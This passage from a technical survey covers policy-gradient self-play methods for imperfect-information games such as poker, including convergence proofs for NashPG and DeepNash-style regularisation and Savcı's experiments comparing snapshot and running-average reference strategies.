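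*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first guarantee that a policy-gradient method will produce at least one strategy close to the regularised equilibrium during training. The guarantee does not cover the latest strategy.

Kalogiannis and Farina closed that gap in 2025 with *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*. They proved that the current strategies reach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, and that the number of steps and sampled games grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required.

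A player's average winnings are a complicated function of the probabilities at the separate information sets. For example, the probability that the first player in Kuhn poker checks a queen and then calls a bet is the product of the probabilities of those two choices. Gradient methods can get stuck on functions of this kind, at points where no small change helps but a large one would.

A player's winnings are a linear function of their strategy when the strategy is written as the probabilities of whole sequences of actions, such as "check, then call". Kalogiannis and Farina used this to show that, with suitable regularisation, the gradient can't be small while a player's strategy is still far from the best one, so there are no false resting points.

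In their version of self-play, the players take turns updating, and one learns much faster than the other so that it stays close to a best response. Before each game, each player tosses a biased coin. On heads, it picks one of its information sets at random and plays the actions that lead there. Without this, the players might almost never visit some situations and so learn little about them.

The theorem covers strategies with separate parameters for every information set. A neural network shares its parameters across all situations, so the proof doesn't apply directly to any of the programs above. Kalogiannis and Farina also point out that magnetic mirror descent has no guarantee of this kind in games with several decisions, despite its good results.

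### NashPG and full-size poker

NashPG combines DeepNash's moving reference strategy with ordinary policy gradients. Yu and colleagues keep the strength of the pull towards the reference constant, train with a PPO-style method until the strategy settles, then make that strategy the new reference and repeat. DeepNash puts the penalty for moving away from the reference into the rewards, whereas NashPG puts it directly into the training objective. Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepNash's algorithm did badly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison because its update rule was less mature than PPO, not because moving the reference was a bad idea.

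The NashPG paper proves that, if the program solves each round exactly, every round brings the strategies strictly closer to equilibrium until they reach one. At least with the usual penalty, the proof assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every complete plan. It doesn't cover the neural version, which solves each round only approximately. In Leduc hold'em and the hidden-move versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe, NashPG's exploitability was equal to or lower than that of earlier methods.

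Yu and colleagues also trained NashPG on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and Battleship. In direct matches it won about as much as, or more than, the other methods they trained. So policy-gradient self-play can run at the scale of full poker without averaging or a model of the game. Nobody knows how close it comes to equilibrium in hold'em, because exploitability can't be calculated in the no-limit game. Matches between programs are a poor substitute for that calculation in a game with cycles, as Lisý and Bowling's test of the competition programs showed.

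### Too weak, too strong or out of date

All these methods depend on the strength of the pull and on its reference. If the pull is too weak, the cycling comes back, as it did in Perolat and colleagues' Leduc experiments. When Sokota and colleagues let the pull fade too quickly, Ataraxos improved rapidly at first, but its choices lost their variety. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. When the pull faded too slowly, the program stayed weak. Sokota and colleagues compare the variety in a strategy to an energy reserve that training uses up.

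A reference can also become outdated and pull the learner back towards an older version of itself. If that pull outweighs the reward from the game, training collapses into a strategy that is easy to beat. Savcı compared three kinds of reference: a fixed one, a snapshot renewed at intervals (as in DeepNash), and a running average of recent versions (GARIP).

The comparison used the Coin Game, in which two players compete to pick up coins on a small grid. Savcı froze each trained player, trained a new opponent against it, and counted the run as a collapse if the opponent came out ahead. A snapshot renewed every 200 steps is up to 200 steps old, and 100 on average. A running average that gives the newest version a weight of 1% is always about 100 steps old. The next table gives the share of runs that collapsed, out of 40 per entry.

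| Greatest age of the reference, in steps | Snapshot | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 47% | 50% |
| 800 | 55% | 75% |

Whether training collapses depends on the reference's greatest age, and a running average is no safer than a snapshot with the same greatest age. The running average has an advantage because its usual settings keep the reference about 100 steps old, while snapshots are commonly kept for 200 steps or more. After Savcı tuned both methods, they reached about the same strength. DeepNash changed the interval between snapshots during training, which these experiments didn't test.

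Savcı's poker results look more favourable to the running average, which had a NashConv of 0.076 in Kuhn poker and 0.074 in Leduc hold'em. Snapshots had 0.30 and 0.23, and a fixed reference had about 0.55 in both games. But these figures are for average strategies, so they don't measure whether the current strategies cycle. Savcı also ran every method at its default settings and expects that tuning would close much of the gap to snapshots. The fixed reference was further disadvantaged because the pull towards it never weakened.

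Pulling a strategy too strongly towards a reference can do harm even when the reference moves. In games with payoff tables, Savcı found that the current strategy and its running average could become too similar too early and stop improving, with NashConv stuck near 0.1. This began at a reference weight of 20% with six actions and 2% with twelve.

The pull can also be unnecessary. In Animal Shogi, a small Japanese relative of chess in which both players see the whole board, plain self-play kept improving with no sign of a cycle. A newly trained opponent won 25% of its games against the plain self-play program and 43% against GARIP, and plain self-play won 59% of its games against GARIP. In Connect Four, plain self-play made little progress, and new opponents won 79% of their games against it and 43% against GARIP.
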